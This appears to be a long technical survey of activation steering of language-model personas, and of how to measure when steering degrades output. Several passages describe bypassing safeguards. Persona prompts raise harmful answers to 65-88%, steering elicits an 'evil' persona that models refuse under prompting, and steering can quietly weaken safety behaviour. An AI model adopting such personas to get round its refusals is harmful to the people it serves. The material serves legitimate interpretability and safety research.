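A trait score doesn't show what kind of character a model turns into. In the experiment that produced Alex Carter, Lu and colleagues chose roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer, researcher and economist, because an unsteered model usually plays these while still calling itself an AI. When they asked Qwen 3 32B, playing an economist, where it came from, the unsteered model named Alibaba's lab. After a push away from the Assistant, it said it was born in "the vibrant city of São Paulo". After a larger push, it gave the year 1993 and urged the user to "go out there and find the answer".

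Of the three models, Llama 3.3 70B dropped the Assistant persona most readily, and it adopted human personas and software-like ones, with names such as "Echo" or "AccountBot", equally often. Under extreme pushes, Llama and Gemma both shifted to mystical, poetic prose, while Qwen often continued to invent human personas. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that the average character at the far end of the axis differs in each model.

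They also steered in the opposite direction, toward the Assistant, using prompts meant to pull the model away from it. Each of the 1,100 test prompts gave the model a persona likely to help with a harmful request, followed by the request. Without steering, 65.3% to 88.5% of the answers were harmful, depending on the model. The same requests without the persona produced harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time.

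Steering toward the Assistant made harmful answers significantly less common. The model usually gave a harmless answer to roughly the same question instead of refusing. When playing an "eco-extremist", for example, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of the vandalism and cyber attacks it had recommended without steering. Steering away from the Assistant increased harmful answers only slightly, perhaps because there was little room for them to increase, and at high strengths it reduced the quality of the text.

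Part of this effect seems to predate chat training, since the Assistant end of the axis already represents a helpful kind of person in base models, which have not learned to play the Assistant. Lu and colleagues added the axis to base versions of Gemma and Llama and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". As they pushed toward the Assistant end, more completions described therapists, consultants and other supportive professions, and fewer described a spiritual or religious purpose.

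### When the reasons and the choices part

A persona should affect what a model decides as well as how it talks. *Persona Vectors in Games* tests this by steering Qwen 2.5 7B with an altruism vector in games from experimental economics. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and chooses how much to give to another player, who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and $55 at a steering strength of 3.

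Its reasoning changed to match. The word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer at a strength of −3, 0.2 times without steering and 0.02 times at 3, while "kind" rose from zero to about one use per answer. Up to this point, steering produced the persona the vector was named for.

At higher strengths in either direction, the answers became more alike, the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the amount it gave no longer always matched the reasons it had just stated. Large positive pushes also made the language grandiose. In the Apology Game, where the model decides how much to pay a player it once cost $100, the judge's altruism rating tripled as the strength rose from 0 to 5, but the payment rose by only half. Negative pushes were even less reliable. Beyond −2, they increased offers in two of the games, although subtracting altruism should reduce them.

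A second vector, for forgiveness, made the model sound more forgiving without making it act that way, even at strengths that kept its answers coherent. After another player had betrayed its trust, the steered model talked about "rebuilding confidence" and the judge rated it as more forgiving. But it entrusted that player with less money than before, around $30, and explained the small sum as a careful first step. A judge reading for tone would have missed this, so tests of a persona that makes decisions should measure those decisions directly.

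### Traits that the defaults leave out

Some traits respond to steering much more than others, in a fairly regular pattern. The July 2026 audit in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* raised the steering strength from 0 to 2.5 for 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In the audit, a trait counts as natural if the model scores at least 70 out of 100 on it without steering and gains no more than 10 points with it. The table shows the number of natural traits in each area and the gain averaged over all the area's traits and several layers.

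| Area | Traits | Natural (Qwen3 / gpt-oss) | Average gain (Qwen3 / gpt-oss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General personality and style | 19 | 3 / 7 | 21.4 / 11.3 |
| Behaviour as a clinician | 17 | 6 / 6 | 18.4 / 11.6 |
| Teaching young children | 8 | 6 / 7 | 8.1 / 3.7 |
| Carrying out tasks as an agent | 9 | 9 / 9 | 3.8 / 2.4 |

The biggest gains were in traits that developers train models to avoid, or at least have no reason to encourage, such as hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the clinician traits as desirable and ten as undesirable. Both models showed six of the desirable traits by default and none of the undesirable ones. Similarly, in Bas and Novak's model, steering produced a hallucination score more than 60 points higher than prompting did.

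This is partly because a trait that starts at 95 out of 100 can gain at most 5 points, so defaults would look resistant even if every vector worked equally well. Subtracting the vectors would be a fairer test, but the audit did not do this systematically. Feng and colleagues found that adding their "dependable" vector did not raise the trait's score, but subtracting it lowered the score by about 25 points, which suggests that some natural traits do respond to subtraction.

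The audit also steered Qwen3 toward two of the general traits at once, each at a strength of 2.5, for all 171 pairs. In 64 pairs the model showed both traits, in 67 one trait dominated, and in 40 both scores fell by more than 20 points. All 40 of those pairs combined two traits that the model did not show by default. These drops may be ordinary overshoot, since two vectors together push the model further than one. The model can better keep a default trait under overshoot because it returns to that trait without steering.

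The usual method failed for the evil trait because gpt-oss refused to write evil answers when prompted to, which left nothing to average. The researchers instead got the vector from a version of the model that someone else had fine-tuned to be less scrupulous, and added it to the original. The evil score reached 61.6 with a spread of 44 points, which suggests that many answers were either thoroughly evil or not evil at all. Some of the remaining refusals appeared in the model's written reasoning, which identified the harmful turn and then moved away from it.

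### Prompting as the rival

Prompting a model to act like a pirate doesn't require access to its activations. Bas and Novak compared prompting with steering on all 50 behaviours. These are the average trait scores for four of their categories. The prompting scores are from Llama.

| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
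| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The proposed explanation is that a vector can change a model's disposition but cannot supply knowledge. It can make a model sound anxious, but playing Marie Curie convincingly also requires facts about her life, and a prompt that names her lets the model draw on whatever it knows. Steering also did worse than prompting on professions, scoring 40 to 60 points lower for "doctor".

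The averages don't fit the paper's own account of the strength tests, in which archetypes and style rules had the highest peaks, and personality traits peaked lower and declined earlier. Personality traits averaged 90.8, so their peak must have been at least that high. Archetypes would then have needed an even higher peak, yet they averaged only 67.1. The two sets of figures may come from different strengths, but Bas and Novak don't say which strengths went into the averages. The ranking of categories is therefore uncertain, though public figures come last in both accounts and the gap is wide.

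The same uncertainty affects the reported damage to relevance and coherence. With steering, relevance averaged 44.0 and coherence 49.3. With prompting, relevance was 78.6 or 82.4, depending on the model, and coherence was about 88. If the steering averages include strengths near 20, we can learn little from them about how much damage a well-chosen push does.

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a request such as "be funny" into changes to a handful of sparse autoencoder features. They used the tool's default setting with 14 such requests while Llama models answered 171 multiple-choice exam questions and explained their reasoning. A judge rated behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5.

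| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no request | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64% |
| Llama 8B, prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46% |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 53% |
| Llama 70B, no request | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86% |
| Llama 70B, prompt | 3.1 | 4.9 | 87% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73% |
| Llama 70B, both | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79% |

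Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best balance. But the prompts hardly changed the models' behaviour, by 0.2 points on the small model and almost nothing on the large one, which would explain why they did no harm. Auto Steer did change their behaviour, but it also did a lot of damage, which varied widely with the request. The small model got 25% of the questions right when steered toward an educational style, 32% when steered toward humour, and 61% when steered toward conciseness. Steering toward humour also cut its coherence to 1.4. The researchers tried only one steering strength, so a weaker one might have kept more of the accuracy.

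For personas, *DIAL* (2026) offers a closer match between the two methods. It trains an adapter that takes a description of the persona and chooses a new steering direction for every token, instead of using a fixed vector. The adapter pushes the activation only if its projection is below a threshold, similar to activation capping. The adapter's training target is computed without steering. As in the simplified model, the target multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(z)). Here M(z) is the logarithm of the token's probability with the persona prompt minus the logarithm without it, computed in the actual conversation instead of averaged over many contexts. At α = 1 the target is the prompted model, and at α = 2 it exaggerates the prompt's effect.

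Researchers can also generate text from the target directly by running the model twice for every token, a method called classifier-free guidance. On Gemma 2 9B, raising α from 0.5 to 2 increased the score for expressing a concept from 0.23 to 1.58 out of 2 and lowered fluency from 1.60 to 1.28. Because guidance leaves the activations alone, this suggests that some of the damage from strong steering comes from multiplying the probabilities, and not only from pushing the activations out of their normal region.

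The persona tests covered seven characters, including an evil, an apathetic and a humorous one, and three judge models provided the scores. In the table, the first number is the persona score and the second is coherence, both out of 100.

| Model | No persona | Prompt | Adapter, α = 2 | Prompt and adapter, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.1 / 98.3 | 92.6 / 84.2 | 90.9 / 73.9 | 94.2 / 78.5 |
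| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.2 / 97.5 | 76.9 / 89.2 | 84.8 / 69.5 | 84.9 / 83.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.5 / 96.3 | 91.9 / 86.4 | 53.6 / 69.8 | 92.4 / 75.7 |
| Phi-4 14B | 11.4 / 98.2 | 64.9 / 91.5 | 80.8 / 72.4 | 78.2 / 80.6 |
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 21.5 / 92.7 | 88.9 / 68.4 | 84.9 / 54.4 | 91.7 / 57.1 |
| Ministral 8B | 20.2 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 78.2 | 86.7 / 44.7 | 90.8 / 67.1 |

Prompting lowered coherence in every model, by 7 to 24 points. Some of this drop may occur because the models followed the prompt. One of the seven characters hallucinates, and a judge that treats hallucinations as confusion will give it a lower coherence score.

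When prompting and the adapter express the persona about equally strongly, prompting leaves the text more coherent. On Ministral, both reached a persona score of about 87, but coherence was 78.2 with the prompt and 44.7 with the adapter. On Qwen, the adapter at α = 1.5 scored 78.2 for persona, slightly more than the prompt, but lost 11 more points of coherence. A fixed vector would probably do worse. On a benchmark of 500 concepts, *DIAL* lists an overall score of 0.32 out of 2 for a vector computed as the difference between two averages, and 1.05 for prompting.

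Steering works better than prompting when someone wants only a mild version of a persona. When the prompt included an instruction to follow the persona at level 0.5 or level 2, persona scores changed by at most 6.6 points between the lowest and highest levels. Raising the adapter's α from 0.5 to 2 changed them by 34 to 66 points. On Gemma, α = 0.5 produced a persona score of 30.6 with coherence at 96.3, and none of the tested prompts achieved such a mild effect. Steering can also produce a persona that the model refuses to adopt when prompted. Phi-4 scored 0 for evil with the prompt and 24.4 with the adapter.

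A prompt may override a vector that pushes against it. In the Big Five study, *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Llama 3.3 70B had to pick five statements about itself from a list of ten, half of them extraverted and half introverted. Steering moved its choices in steps from one half to the other. When the prompt described an extraverted character, however, steering made no difference at any strength within the usable range. On the S-shaped curve of Bigelow and colleagues, such a prompt would put the model so far along the upper flat part that no usable push could bring it back down. The same vectors had little visible effect on open-ended answers, although the team only inspected these and did not score them.

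Persona prompts also have drawbacks that a coherence score doesn't measure. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected requests from real chat logs in which the user had given the model a role, such as a cardiologist writing a hospital guideline. They ran each request with and without the role, and attached the same checkable rules to both versions, such as avoiding commas. With the role, strict compliance with the rules fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Expert depth rose in seven of the eight, by almost 20 points in the four Qwen models. Compliance fell most in Llama 3.3 70B, by 30 points, while its depth rose by one point.

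## Recognising that a model has been pushed too far

A developer raising the steering strength needs a measure that changes before the answers become useless. Exam scores are a poor choice, though they are objective and easy to collect, because they can stay almost level while the model loses the ability to write a sensible paragraph. Izawa and colleagues found this when they steered Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B toward and away from six personas and ran several standard tests alongside the coherence score.

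### Coherence falls before the benchmarks do

Five of the ten system prompts called for the persona and five for its opposite, the same split used to build the vectors. The team averaged the scores over five runs of 200 answers per persona.

Bas and Novak had already seen coherence fall as the push grew. Izawa and colleagues found that it fell at smaller strengths, and more steeply, when they amplified a persona than when they suppressed it. This held for all six personas in both models. A strength that is safe for suppressing a persona may therefore be far too strong for amplifying it.

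They attribute the difference to how unusual the amplified behaviour is for the model. The starting activation also contributes when the prompt already asks for the persona. If p is the average activation in the persona and n the average for its opposite, the vector is p − n. Subtracting it from p gives n, where the model has produced real answers. Adding it gives 2p − n, where the model may never have been. But under the other five prompts the activation starts near n, so adding the vector gives roughly p and subtracting it gives the less familiar 2n − p. The starting activation can therefore be only part of the explanation.

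The table gives the scores of some sample answers from Qwen. The system prompt already specified the persona, so even the answers at α = 0 are in character.

| α | Humorous: trait | Humorous: coherence | "Loser": trait | "Loser": coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
| 1 | 91.2 | 45.6 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
| 2 | 68.8 | 2.2 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
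| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

In the humorous answers, which are about recycling, the model still gives numbered tips at α = 1, but they drift to Bruce Willis and *Back to the Future*. At α = 1.5 the answer starts with paper and plastic bottles and ends in a string of "like" and "no". The helpless answers, about a missed deadline, stay coherent at higher α and mostly just get wordier. There is only one answer at each setting, so the exact α values mean little.

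Even without steering, the humorous answer scored only 78.3 for coherence, probably because a joke about burying a smartphone at sea looks a bit like confusion. The fair baseline for a steered persona is therefore the coherence score of the same persona produced by a prompt, not a perfect score.

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except the hallucinating one, even at strengths where free text had already broken down. The larger drop for the hallucinating persona may not be a sign of damage, since its vector pushes the model to make up facts. In Qwen, the team also added this vector at an earlier layer than the others, which might matter too.

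### Why an exam score stays flat

The answer to an MMLU question is a single letter, and Izawa and colleagues always took the model's most probable token as its answer. Suppose that B is correct and has a probability of 0.60 without steering. A strong push lowers this to 0.40, leaves 0.15 for the other three letters, and spreads 0.45 over many irrelevant words, none of them above 0.10. B is still the most probable token, so the model would be marked correct with or without steering. In the persona tests, the researchers drew each token at random according to its probability, and with these probabilities the model would write an irrelevant word 45% of the time.

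Some tests are even easier for a broken model to pass. The multiple-choice tests in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compare only the scores of the candidate answers. A model that was about to write "like" would still pass if it scored the correct answer, B, above A, C and D.

Longer answers are also more likely to show the damage. If the push spoils one token in 200, only 0.5% of one-token answers contain a spoiled token, compared with 47% of 128-token answers and 78% of 300-token answers. The model then computes later tokens from text that includes the spoiled ones. Once it has written "like, like", another "like" is more probable even without steering. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (2026) lists this kind of feedback among several proposed causes of repetition. Others are repetitive training text and, in the paper's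 own account, a collapse of the path that the model's internal states follow as it writes.

Exam scores do fall eventually. Taimeskhanov and colleagues saw MMLU scores drop as they steered a model harder toward evil. Sprejer and colleagues had models explain their reasoning as well as answer the questions, and their small model got 46% right with Auto Steer, compared with 66% with a prompt. Their steering method was different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that asking the model to write out its reasoning before it gives the letter would be an easy way to make the exam test free text too.

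### What perplexity and rule checks miss

Izawa and colleagues, like Vu and Nguyen, measured the perplexity of the steered text under the unsteered model. In Qwen, perplexity rose about equally whether they steered toward the persona or away from it, although coherence fell much faster when they steered toward it. In Llama, the two measures matched better, but not exactly.

Perplexity can mislead in either direction. It rises when a pirate persona succeeds, because pirate speech is less predictable than ordinary prose, and it falls when the model gets stuck in a loop, because repeated words are easy to predict. A longer loop therefore makes an answer look healthier. Suppose a steered answer has 100 tokens of confused text with a perplexity of 50, followed by 100 tokens of a loop in which each token has a probability of 0.9. The perplexity of the whole answer is √(50 × 1.11), or about 7.5.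 If the loop runs for 300 tokens, the perplexity drops to 2.9, close to the 2.6 that Vu and Nguyen measured for Qwen 2.5 7B without steering.

The third test was IFEval, which gives a model instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas. Scores declined modestly, but coherence collapsed at lower steering strengths. IFEval is a poor early warning because a rambling answer can still be long enough and free of commas. It is still worth running, because a coherent answer can ignore the required format.

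### Loops and early endings

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, a study from a 2026 ICML workshop, sorts the most obvious failures into two types. In repetition collapse the model gets stuck repeating itself, and in truncation collapse the answer breaks off. The study defines a quantitative criterion for each type, so researchers can count failures without a judge model. The experiments used contrastive activation addition on Llama 3.1 8B with seven behaviours relevant to alignment, meaning whether a model acts as people intend.

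Collapse came abruptly, and steering strength alone did not determine when it happened. Some behaviours were more vulnerable than others, and which steering direction was more vulnerable depended on the behaviour. A builder therefore has to test each vector in each direction, increasing the strength in small steps. Steering only the early tokens of an answer reduced collapse and kept most of the intended effect, which fits the idea that a loop needs time to build up.

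A simple measure of repetition is the share of three-word sequences that have already occurred in the same answer. An answer with 30 different words followed by "like" 20 times has 48 three-word sequences, and 17 of them, or 35%, are repeats. Ordinary prose also repeats some phrases, so the useful comparison is with unsteered answers to the same questions.

Steering may truncate answers by making the model stop too early. A model ends its answer by producing a special end token, and steering can change the probability of that token like any other. If its probability at each step rises from 0.5% to 5%, the average answer shrinks from 200 tokens to 20. If the probability falls, the answer runs on until the program cuts it off. A coherence judge may miss answers that end too early, since a short answer can be clear. Recording the length of each answer and whether it ended by itself catches both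 problems.

Izawa and colleagues also noticed words in capitals and missing line breaks when they read low-coherence answers. These signs were common in the passionate, humorous and sycophantic personas, and rarer in the other three. Capitals alone are weak evidence of low coherence. One passionate appeal to save a bookshop used them in most of its sentences and still scored about 85 for coherence and 99.4 for the trait.

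Invented facts are harder to spot. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries, and found that high steering strengths consistently produced repetition and factual hallucinations. A fluent summary with a false claim looks fine to anyone who hasn't read the source document, so the judge needs to have it.

### Damage inside fluent sentences

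Steering can also make an answer worse without making it look broken. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used 11 sets of questions on behaviours such as conscientiousness and wealth seeking, and steered the models at four strengths in each direction.

The team drew its list of qualities from the answers rather than choosing it in advance. A judge model compared 288 pairs of steered and unsteered answers and named how they differed, producing 1,028 candidates. One person merged these into 26 qualities, and the team kept the 15 on which the judge agreed well enough with a human reader. The judge then scored every answer on each quality as absent (0), moderate (1) or strong (2).

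Of the 495 combinations of model, question set and quality, 424 (86%) showed a statistically significant change. With up to 1,000 questions in a set, even a small shift can be significant, so the changes that recurred across tests are more informative. Steered answers were more ambiguous in 94% of the tests and more contradictory in 91%. They used more metaphors in 76% and were more repetitive in 61%. Formality fell more often than it rose (46% against 30%), as did the use of evidence (49% against 33%). Reasoning became deeper in Qwen and shallower in the other two models.

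Stronger steering generally produced larger changes. Perplexity would have been little help in detecting them, because its correlation with any of the 15 qualities never exceeded 0.38.

Whether a change counts as damage depends on the persona. A pirate should be less formal than the Assistant and may well use more metaphors, but contradicting himself halfway through an answer isn't part of the persona. It makes sense to decide which qualities the persona should change and to treat shifts in the others as side effects.

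### Testing what the persona should leave alone

The suite from Yang and colleagues covers more than any of these studies. For each steered model, it measures how well the output expresses the intended concept and checks for eleven possible side effects, including changes in fluency, relevance to the question, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness, harmful answers and needless refusals. The team tested 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using concepts taken from a sparse autoencoder's features instead of personas.

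One of the methods used the difference between two averages, which is also how a persona vector is calculated. On Gemma 2 9B, at the strength with the best overall score, it raised the concept score by 0.46 out of 2 but lowered relevance by 0.38 and fluency by 0.14. A judge who read only for fluency would have missed most of the damage. An ordinary prompt raised the concept score by 1.08 and lowered relevance and fluency by 0.04 each.

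A steering strength that is acceptable in English may be too strong in other languages. On Gemma 2 2B, the same kind of vector expressed the concept about as well, on average, in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as in English. But relevance fell by 0.61 in those languages, compared with 0.27 in English, and fluency fell by 0.58, compared with 0.26.

Yang and colleagues average the eleven side effects into one number, which makes methods easier to compare but can hide a serious fault. If one measure loses half its range and the other ten stay the same, the average worsens by less than 0.05. Small gains can also mislead. Some weak pushes raised the 2B model's MMLU scores, but the gains disappeared or became losses when the team reversed the direction. The gains probably came from an overlap between the concept and the exam.

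Predicting side effects from the vectors would save work. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tested this across 67 behaviours in three models and found that the similarity between two steering directions explains at most 23% of how steering one behaviour changes the other. The paper's own forecasting method ranked the likely side effects better than similarity did, which could help a builder decide what to test first.

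Any fixed set of tests has gaps. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), researchers chose their settings to protect a particular group of abilities, but the steering could still damage others. Success on the original tests also did not always carry over to free text. The final check should therefore use questions and tests that were not used to choose the steering strength. Goyal and Daumé found in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) that steering can also weaken a model's safety behaviour while its fluency and benchmark scores look fine.

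### How far to trust the judge

Most of these measures depend on a judge model. The three people who checked Izawa and colleagues' trait scores also compared pairs of answers for coherence, and agreed with the judge 91.7% of the time. The pairs were again easy to tell apart, so this doesn't show whether the judge can distinguish a coherence score of 85 from one of 75.

Agreement on coherence also varied by persona. It was 100% for the passionate, humorous and sycophantic personas, where capitals and missing line breaks often made the bad answer easy to spot, and 80% for the evil and helpless personas, where these signs were rarer. With ten pairs per persona, the difference could be due to chance, but it may mean that the judge is less reliable when the damage is harder to see.

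Harder comparisons give lower agreement. Yang and colleagues took their three judging rubrics from an earlier benchmark, whose developers had asked five people to score 30 steered answers each. The scores of any two people had an average correlation of 0.57, and the judge's correlation with the people was 0.58. So the judge was about as good as another person, but people don't agree very closely on such answers. For 12 of the 15 qualities in the study by Adarsh and colleagues, agreement with one human reader averaged 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. (The other three were too rare for this measure.)

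Averaging reduces the judge's independent errors. If the judge is typically off by 20 points on a single answer, the average over 200 answers is typically off by about 1.4. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that affects many answers the same way, such as a tendency to rate exaggerated answers as more in character.

Relying on the trait score alone is especially risky. In the sample answers, the helpless persona's trait score kept rising up to α = 2.5, the strongest push shown, while coherence fell to 37. A builder who recorded only the trait score would have chosen that strength. The humorous answer that consisted largely of the word "like" still scored 55.9 for humour.

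Yang and colleagues guard against this by scoring the concept (C), relevance (R) and fluency (F) separately from 0 to 2 and combining them with a harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/R + 1/F)

If any score is 0, the overall score is 0. An answer that ignores the question gets 0 overall, even if it scores 2 for fluency and 2 for expressing the concept. An ordinary average would give it 1.33, a decent score for an unusable answer.

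Someone should also read the answers. Adarsh and colleagues tried to undo unwanted changes by adding a second vector. The judge scored only the quality they were trying to restore, and counted 78% of the attempts as successful. The team then read 484 of these successes and found that 74% were clean, but 16% were repetitive and 4% made no sense.

### A checklist

Each measure needs a baseline from the unsteered model and, where possible, from the same persona produced by a prompt.

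| Symptom | Measure that catches it |
|---|---|
| Confused or rambling answers | Coherence score on full-length answers, recorded next to the trait score |
| Answers that drift away from the question | Separate relevance score |
| Loops | Share of repeated three-word sequences |
| Answers that stop early or never end | Length, and whether the model ended the answer itself |
| Fluent answers that are vague, contradictory or poorly supported | Side-by-side comparison with unsteered answers, one quality at a time |
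| Invented facts | Comparison with a source document or known answers |
| Lost knowledge or reasoning | Exam questions with written reasoning |
| Ignored format or length rules | Rule checks such as IFEval |
| Weaker safety behaviour | Dedicated safety tests |
| Damage that appears only in some uses | The same checks in other languages and on new questions |

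## Choosing where and how hard to push

A builder who can measure both the persona and the damage can search for a good steering setting in six steps:

1. Pick a few candidate layers.
2. Measure the typical activation length at each one and express every strength as a fraction of it.
3. Generate answers at a range of strengths in each layer.
4. Discard the settings that break the text.
5. From the rest, choose the strongest persona that stays within a quality budget set in advance.
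6. Test that setting on questions that played no part in choosing it.

### Units for the strength

The second step is necessary because the same coefficient can be a gentle push in one model and a destructive one in another. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B to make them less sycophantic. They scaled every steering vector to length 1, so α was the length of the push. They tried values up to 5,000 on Gemma but only up to 500 on Qwen, because Qwen's activations are much shorter at the layer they steered. For their main vectors, they settled on 2,000 for Gemma and 200 for Qwen. When they added a random vector to Qwen at 2,000, it wrote repetitive non-answers.

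*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) attributes such differences to model size, since activations get longer as models grow. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma is the smaller of these two models. The paper's remedy, which works whatever the cause, is to choose the relative strength first and calculate α from it:

α = relative strength × typical length of h / length of v

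If activations typically have length 80 and the vector has length 20, a relative strength of 0.35 requires α = 1.4. At a layer where activations have length 160, the same relative strength requires α = 2.8.

Activation length also changes from layer to layer. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) found that it was roughly equal to the layer number in Llama 3.1 8B. A push of length 8 therefore has a relative strength of about 0.53 at layer 15 and 0.32 at layer 25.

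The typical length can be an average for the layer or the length of each token's own activation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses each token's own length, with fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At a given fraction, this rotates every activation that is perpendicular to the vector by the same angle. In Aparin and Gaintseva's tests, rotating activations by equal angles did much more harm than adding the same vector to every token, so the layer average may be the safer default.

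*How Far Can You Steer?* reports both α and the relative strength for the selected settings. Other researchers need α to repeat a run and the relative strength to compare it with their own runs.

### Candidate layers

The middle of the model is the usual place to start, since Taimeskhanov and colleagues often got words unrelated to the concept when they steered at early layers. Testing every layer is rarely necessary. Chen and colleagues tested every fourth layer to find the best place to add their persona vectors, according to Izawa and colleagues. In a 32-layer model, that leaves eight candidates, or about four after dropping the earliest and latest.

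A layer where a probe can detect the persona accurately may still be a poor place to steer. Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, trained a probe at each of the 28 layers of Llama 3.2 3B. The probes were almost equally accurate, with the best at the last layer, but steering worked best at the middle layers. The only reliable way to compare layers is to steer at each one and score the resulting text.

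*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests four relative strengths at each candidate layer, using 20 new prompts per trait. It then uses a minimum coherence requirement to choose one strength for each model, which was 0.50 for Llama, Mistral and Qwen and 0.25 for Gemma. Sometimes two layers perform so similarly that either is a defensible choice. In Qwen, layer 14 had a higher steering score than layer 16 (0.589 against 0.561) but lower coherence (90.4% against 93.2%).

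Steering at several layers at once makes the search for good settings much larger and may not help enough to justify the extra work. Louapre tuned eight vectors in four layers together and got only slightly better results than with one well-chosen vector.

### A search through 224 settings

Wei and colleagues needed their settings for an art installation based on *Typhoon*, Joseph Conrad's novella about a steamer that sails through a hurricane. Llama 3.2 3B continues the story indefinitely from its own output, and steering makes the prose calmer or stormier. An artist on the team rated all 529 paragraphs of the novella on the Beaufort wind scale, from 0 for calm to 12 for a hurricane. The steering vector is the average activation of the 74 calmest passages minus that of the 117 stormiest. This vector controls mood and style rather than a persona, but the same search would work for a persona.

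They tried eight relative strengths between 0.05 and 0.5 at each of the 28 layers, or 224 settings. At each setting, the model continued each of five calm and five stormy passages twice, once with a push toward calm and once toward storm. That gave 20 continuations per setting and 4,480 in total. A probe rated how stormy each continuation was, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its coherence from 1 to 5.

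They used both ratings because the probe could score broken text as a very violent storm. To check the judge, they also had it rate Conrad's own passages, which averaged 4.91, so it wasn't marking prose down for being literary or violent.

Steering the middle layers at moderate to high strength changed storminess the most but also reduced coherence. Pushing a calm passage toward storm was easier than pushing a stormy one toward calm, which is another reason to tune each direction separately. At some of the strongest settings, the judge gave no rating to any of the continuations. These settings should count as failures, because leaving out unrated continuations would make the worst settings look better than they are.

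Wei and colleagues kept only settings with an average coherence above 2.5. From these they chose eight, spread evenly from calm to storm, with an average coherence of 3.5. Someone who wants a persona with adjustable intensity could do the same instead of looking for a single best setting. The cutoff of 2.5 is lenient, because a 2 on their rubric means the text is often disjointed or repetitive. It may suit an artwork about losing control of a machine, but would be too low for most chat products.

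The search also tested only one passage at a time. When the model wrote 529 passages in a row, continuing from its own output with a fixed setting for each storm level, a different judge marked 65% of them as degenerate, compared with 50% without steering and 44% with a prompt that described the weather. The two judges used different rubrics, so these percentages can't be compared directly with the earlier coherence scores. They do suggest testing a setting on text as long as the final use requires.

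### The largest usable strength comes first

Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose first finding α⋆, the largest strength before the model clearly breaks down, then searching between 0 and α⋆ for the strength that best expresses the persona within a quality limit, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy. This works because a moderate push makes the persona's words more likely before a stronger one overrides the prompt.

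There are two signs that α has passed α⋆: the probability is concentrated on a few tokens, or the output hardly depends on the prompt. The first sign can be misleading. In the three-word greeting example, "arr" had a probability of 0.93 at α = 4, but "hello" had 0.90 without steering. Unlike an oversteered model, a healthy model would favour a different word if given a different prompt.

A builder can check whether the push is too strong with a test that takes little compute and needs no judge. The builder gives the steered model the openings of several unrelated texts, such as a letter about tax and a football report, and compares its probabilities for the next token. If they are nearly the same after every opening, the push is too strong. The builder can double the strength until this happens, then focus on testing lower strengths.

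For the second step, a coherence score is often a better way to limit damage than cross-entropy on ordinary text, which rises even when the model is successfully talking like a pirate. The theory narrows the search for α but doesn't replace it. The strength at which a word's probability peaks depends on the prompt, so even a carefully chosen α is a compromise between prompts.

### A narrow range around half the activation length

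Louapre's experiment shows how tight that compromise can be, though it steers a topic rather than a character. Louapre aimed to make Llama 3.1 8B refer to the Eiffel Tower in every answer, as Anthropic had done with the Golden Gate Bridge in a 2024 public demonstration. Louapre took a vector of length 1 from a sparse autoencoder and added it at layer 15.

A judge scored answers to 50 prompts from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which were mentioning the tower, following the instruction and writing fluently. When the steering strength α was below 5, almost nothing changed. Between 5 and 10, the tower appeared more often, but the other two scores fell steeply. Above 10, the model wrote strings such as "E E E E E" and stopped mentioning the tower. The best α was 8.5, a little over half the typical activation length at that layer.

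Even within this range, the best value of α depended on the prompt. Asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at α = 8 and produced gibberish at α = 11. Asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at α = 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at α = 11. A sweep therefore needs varied questions.

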